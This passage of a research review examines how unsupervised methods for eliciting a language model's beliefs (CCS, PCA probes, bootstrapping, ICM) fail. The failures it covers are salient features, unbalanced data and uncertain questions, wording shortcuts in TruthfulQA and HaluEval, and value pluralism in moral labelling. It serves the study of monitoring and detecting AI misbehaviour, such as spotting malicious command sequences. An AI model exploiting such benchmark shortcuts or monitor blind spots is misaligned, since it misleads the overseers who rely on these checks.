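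Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026 on three problems likely to arise in real use: features that stand out more than truth, training sets made up mostly of one kind of item, and questions without a definite answer. All the methods used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which judged statements without writing out any reasoning.

Some methods, including bootstrapping, only changed the prompt. Others trained probes, either without labels (CCS and PCA) or with correct labels for an easy task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it takes less compute, and they didn't test fine-tuning.

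The probes also relied on information that wouldn't be available in real use. Canavan and colleagues took activations from the layer of the network where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems, and used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's output meant "true".

For the first problem, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K maths problem. One version of the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In other versions, adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed accuracy by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer reduced accuracy more because it stands out more to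 the model.

The experiments also used two datasets that already contained a competing feature. One of them, LIAR, consists of political statements from a fact-checking site, labeled separately for whether they are accurate and whether they are left-wing. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't score well on one by following the other. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method followed political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

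Ignorance may explain some of this failure, since a small model may not know whether many of the statements are accurate. But ignorance alone would produce labels unrelated to politics. Labeling the other dataset, comments from a news site, doesn't require factual knowledge. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, all the methods except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

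ICM showed a similar weakness on Wen and colleagues' poems about the sun, but nothing in that task indicated which property mattered. In this test, the prompt specified the property, and most methods still used a different one.

### Unbalanced training sets

A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour will have mostly good examples, and may have no bad ones. This could be a serious problem for CCS and PCA. If every solution in the training set is correct, every text that calls a solution true is right, and every text that calls one false is wrong. Subtracting the average of each group then removes the difference between right and wrong texts along with the difference between the words "true" and "false". Only other differences between the solutions remain, such as length or style, and a probe can split the set consistently along one of those.

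CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set when all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct, as this argument predicts. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong, a result Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The argument predicts failure in that case too, so it is incomplete.

They also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which ended by running malware. They measured how often a method scored a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy labels wasn't trained on these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With that smaller model, CCS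 could reach 0.75 when its training set was balanced.

These scores may be too favourable. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly tell the two kinds apart by style.

### Questions without a definite answer

A good method should give confident scores on questions that the model can answer and uncertain scores on the rest. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, wrong solutions low, and political claims in between.

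They measured confidence by how much of the overall variation in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ × V(maths) ÷ [½ × V(maths) + ½ × V(politics) + ¼ × (difference between the two averages)²]

V is the variance of the scores. The table shows how this works for some simple sets of scores.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
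| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half +1, half −1 | All +2 | 33% |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods separated right from wrong solutions with scores above 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. But relative confidence was below 60% for every method that didn't use correct labels for these items. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods were overconfident about politics. This fits bootstrapping, which did well on the maths but also produced confident verdicts on the political claims.

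CCS's figure is low for a different reason: it mostly separated the maths from the politics. As the last row of the table shows, relative confidence can be low even if a method treats all the political claims alike. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text are unrealistically different. CCS's result is therefore better evidence that it can pick out the wrong distinction than that it strongly favours some political claims over others.

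### Ensembles and easy labelled examples

Truth may be one of the less prominent features, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or took successive directions from PCA. In one version, they counted a probe's vote normally if it agreed with the current group on more than half the items, and reversed it otherwise. Like majority voting, this depends on the majority being right, so it can't help if most of the probes follow the same wrong feature.

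Another version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task, so a probe that scored 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, hoping that CCS would find features that matter for the hard task and the labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

These combinations helped in some tests. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed accuracy more than politics on LIAR. But no combination did well on all three problems. In the test with political claims, the ensemble of PCA probes that used easy labels was relatively poor at separating right from wrong maths solutions.

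These failures would be hard to notice in real use, because people need methods like these most when they have no correct labels, and labels that follow politics instead of accuracy can still look orderly. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A good score on GSM8K wouldn't show whether a method works for that.

### Wording that gives away TruthfulQA answers

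A method can also look better than it is if a feature other than truth happens to correlate with the right answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found such a feature in the latest version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

A simple classifier was right 68.9% of the time using only six properties of the wording, including length, hedging words such as "probably", and the number of negative words. It had no access to the questions or to the meaning of the answers. Negative words were by far the most useful clue. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones, and "no" in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones.

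Negative words often belong in the correct answer to a question about a myth, because the truth is often that nothing happens, but a model can score well above chance just by preferring answers that deny something. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a 2025 result in which a small language model, fine-tuned to choose an answer without seeing the question, was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy must come from knowledge, since "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is plainly false even without the question.

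To see whether classifiers learn this shortcut, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that reinforced it most, which left 476. They trained classifiers on the activations of nine models, using either the full set or the reduced one. They tested each classifier on 131 new pairs in which the *false* answers had the negative words, hedging and extra length, and on another 131 pairs with natural wording. The table shows five of the nine models and the classifier trained only on the wording.

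| Source of the activations | Reversed wording: trained on full set | Reversed wording: trained on reduced set | Natural wording: trained on full set | Natural wording: trained on reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 45% | 63% | 61% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| ModernBERT-base | 62% | 73% | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59% | 57% | 61% | 59% |
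| None (wording only) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 68% |

When trained on the full set, five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing on the reversed pairs, so they had learned to rely on the wording. Training on the reduced set improved eight of the nine, and training on random subsets of the same size generally didn't help as much. The reversed answers are awkward, such as "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision", which may explain why accuracy stayed low for some models.

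Labels that follow a rule such as "answers that deny something are true" are easy to predict from one another, so ICM could find that rule and score well on TruthfulQA without judging whether the answers are true. Testing on separate questions from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because the rule works on them too. Comparing ICM with training on correct labels wouldn't reveal it either, because that training can teach the same rule.

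Wording alone is unlikely to explain ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, which is far above 68.9%. Wen and colleagues also used a version with several answers to each question, so the wording clue may be stronger or weaker there. But this result already deserved less weight because their consistency check relied on the correct labels, and the wording clue is a further reason. Running ICM on the reduced set and the reversed pairs would show how much it depends on the clue.

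HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, has the same problem as TruthfulQA. Its false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the true ones, and the same six properties separate them almost perfectly.

### Whether truths about values form a coherent whole

All these tests assume that the true labels are coherent, even if other labels are too. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) argues that this assumption may fail for morality and politics. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a "relatively simple web" into which lies don't fit. If so, a model could use the connections between truths to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes.

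Queloz accepts this for subjects such as geography, and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x. Someone who knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. In the same way, a detective can expose witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story will eventually contradict something the detective has established.

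His doubts about values come from pluralism, which he presents as four claims:

- There are many distinct values, not just one.
- Some of them inevitably conflict, as truthfulness and kindness can.
- No common scale or general rule settles every conflict.
- Truths about values therefore needn't fit together into one system.

If someone believes that Paris is west of Prague and that it is east of Prague, at least one of these beliefs is wrong. But if someone thinks they ought to tell a friend the truth and ought to spare the friend's feelings, both beliefs may be right. Choosing one doesn't refute the other, which is why people can regret what they gave up even when they chose well. Queloz concludes that removing such conflicts to make a model's values consistent would distort those values. He adds that it is up to the person who has to act to judge which value matters more in a particular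 case.

The argument depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians think only one thing is valuable in itself, such as satisfied preferences, and Kantians think genuine obligations never conflict.

Even if pluralism is true, it threatens some kinds of coherence more than others. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" support opposite choices but don't contradict each other, so a careful check for logical consistency would keep both. Mutual predictability is more vulnerable. If no general rule decides between honesty and kindness, knowing which should win in one case may not help much in predicting which should win in the next, but a method that favours predictable labels will still tend to impose a rule.

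Some consistency checks could also force a model to accept a false claim. In Wen and colleagues' example about honesty and lying, the check requires exactly one of "A is more harmless than B" and "B is more harmless than A" to be true. But the philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Queloz cites, argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If A and B were on a par in harmlessness, both comparisons would be false, and the model would still have to accept one of them.

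### ICM on moral questions

Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label moral judgments with four pretrained models (Mistral 7B, OLMo2 13B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Prompting the pretrained models or their chat versions gave less accurate labels.

ICM also raised accuracy on ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. On the items about everyday right and wrong, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. The gains were smallest on the utilitarian items, where accuracy rose from 52% to 60% for the smaller Llama and from 76% to 82% for the larger one.

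This does not necessarily contradict Queloz's argument, though it seems to, since utilitarianism is the most systematic of the moral theories in the dataset. The utilitarian items require a model to judge which of two situations is more pleasant, for example a game of hide and seek that made a little brother giggle or one that wore him out enough to take a nap. That can be hard to judge however systematic utilitarianism is.

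It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from coherence. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't compare ICM with a prompt containing a few randomly labelled examples, which produced much of the gain in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests.

In a third test, the models judged 8,094 statements that combined human rights with 213 identities, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models got 11.97% of them wrong, the chat versions 9.85% and ICM 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the test counts only "true" as a correct label, so labelling every statement "true" would get a perfect score. ICM tends to give statements the same label unless they contradict one another, and these statements don't. The result could come from that tendency rather than from moral insight.

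Some of the "errors" may also be accurate, because an answer that a certain group lacks a right may describe how the world treats that group. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

Agreement with the labels in Norm Bank and ETHICS is better evidence, but mainly of what people think. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of its contributors' opinions, not a guide to what is right. The scenarios written for ETHICS came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Its creators kept items on which most annotators agreed, for example four out of five, and discarded ambiguous ones. ICM's high accuracy shows that pretrained models can predict these shared judgments without human labels. This is useful for building an assistant that most people in those countries would find reasonable.

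Matching the majority's labels would be evidence of moral truth only if the majority's judgments were a good guide to it. That is plausible for a case like feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, but Queloz's argument is about cases in which values conflict and thoughtful people remain divided. The ETHICS dataset excludes many such cases, and where people are evenly divided, there is no majority label for ICM to match.
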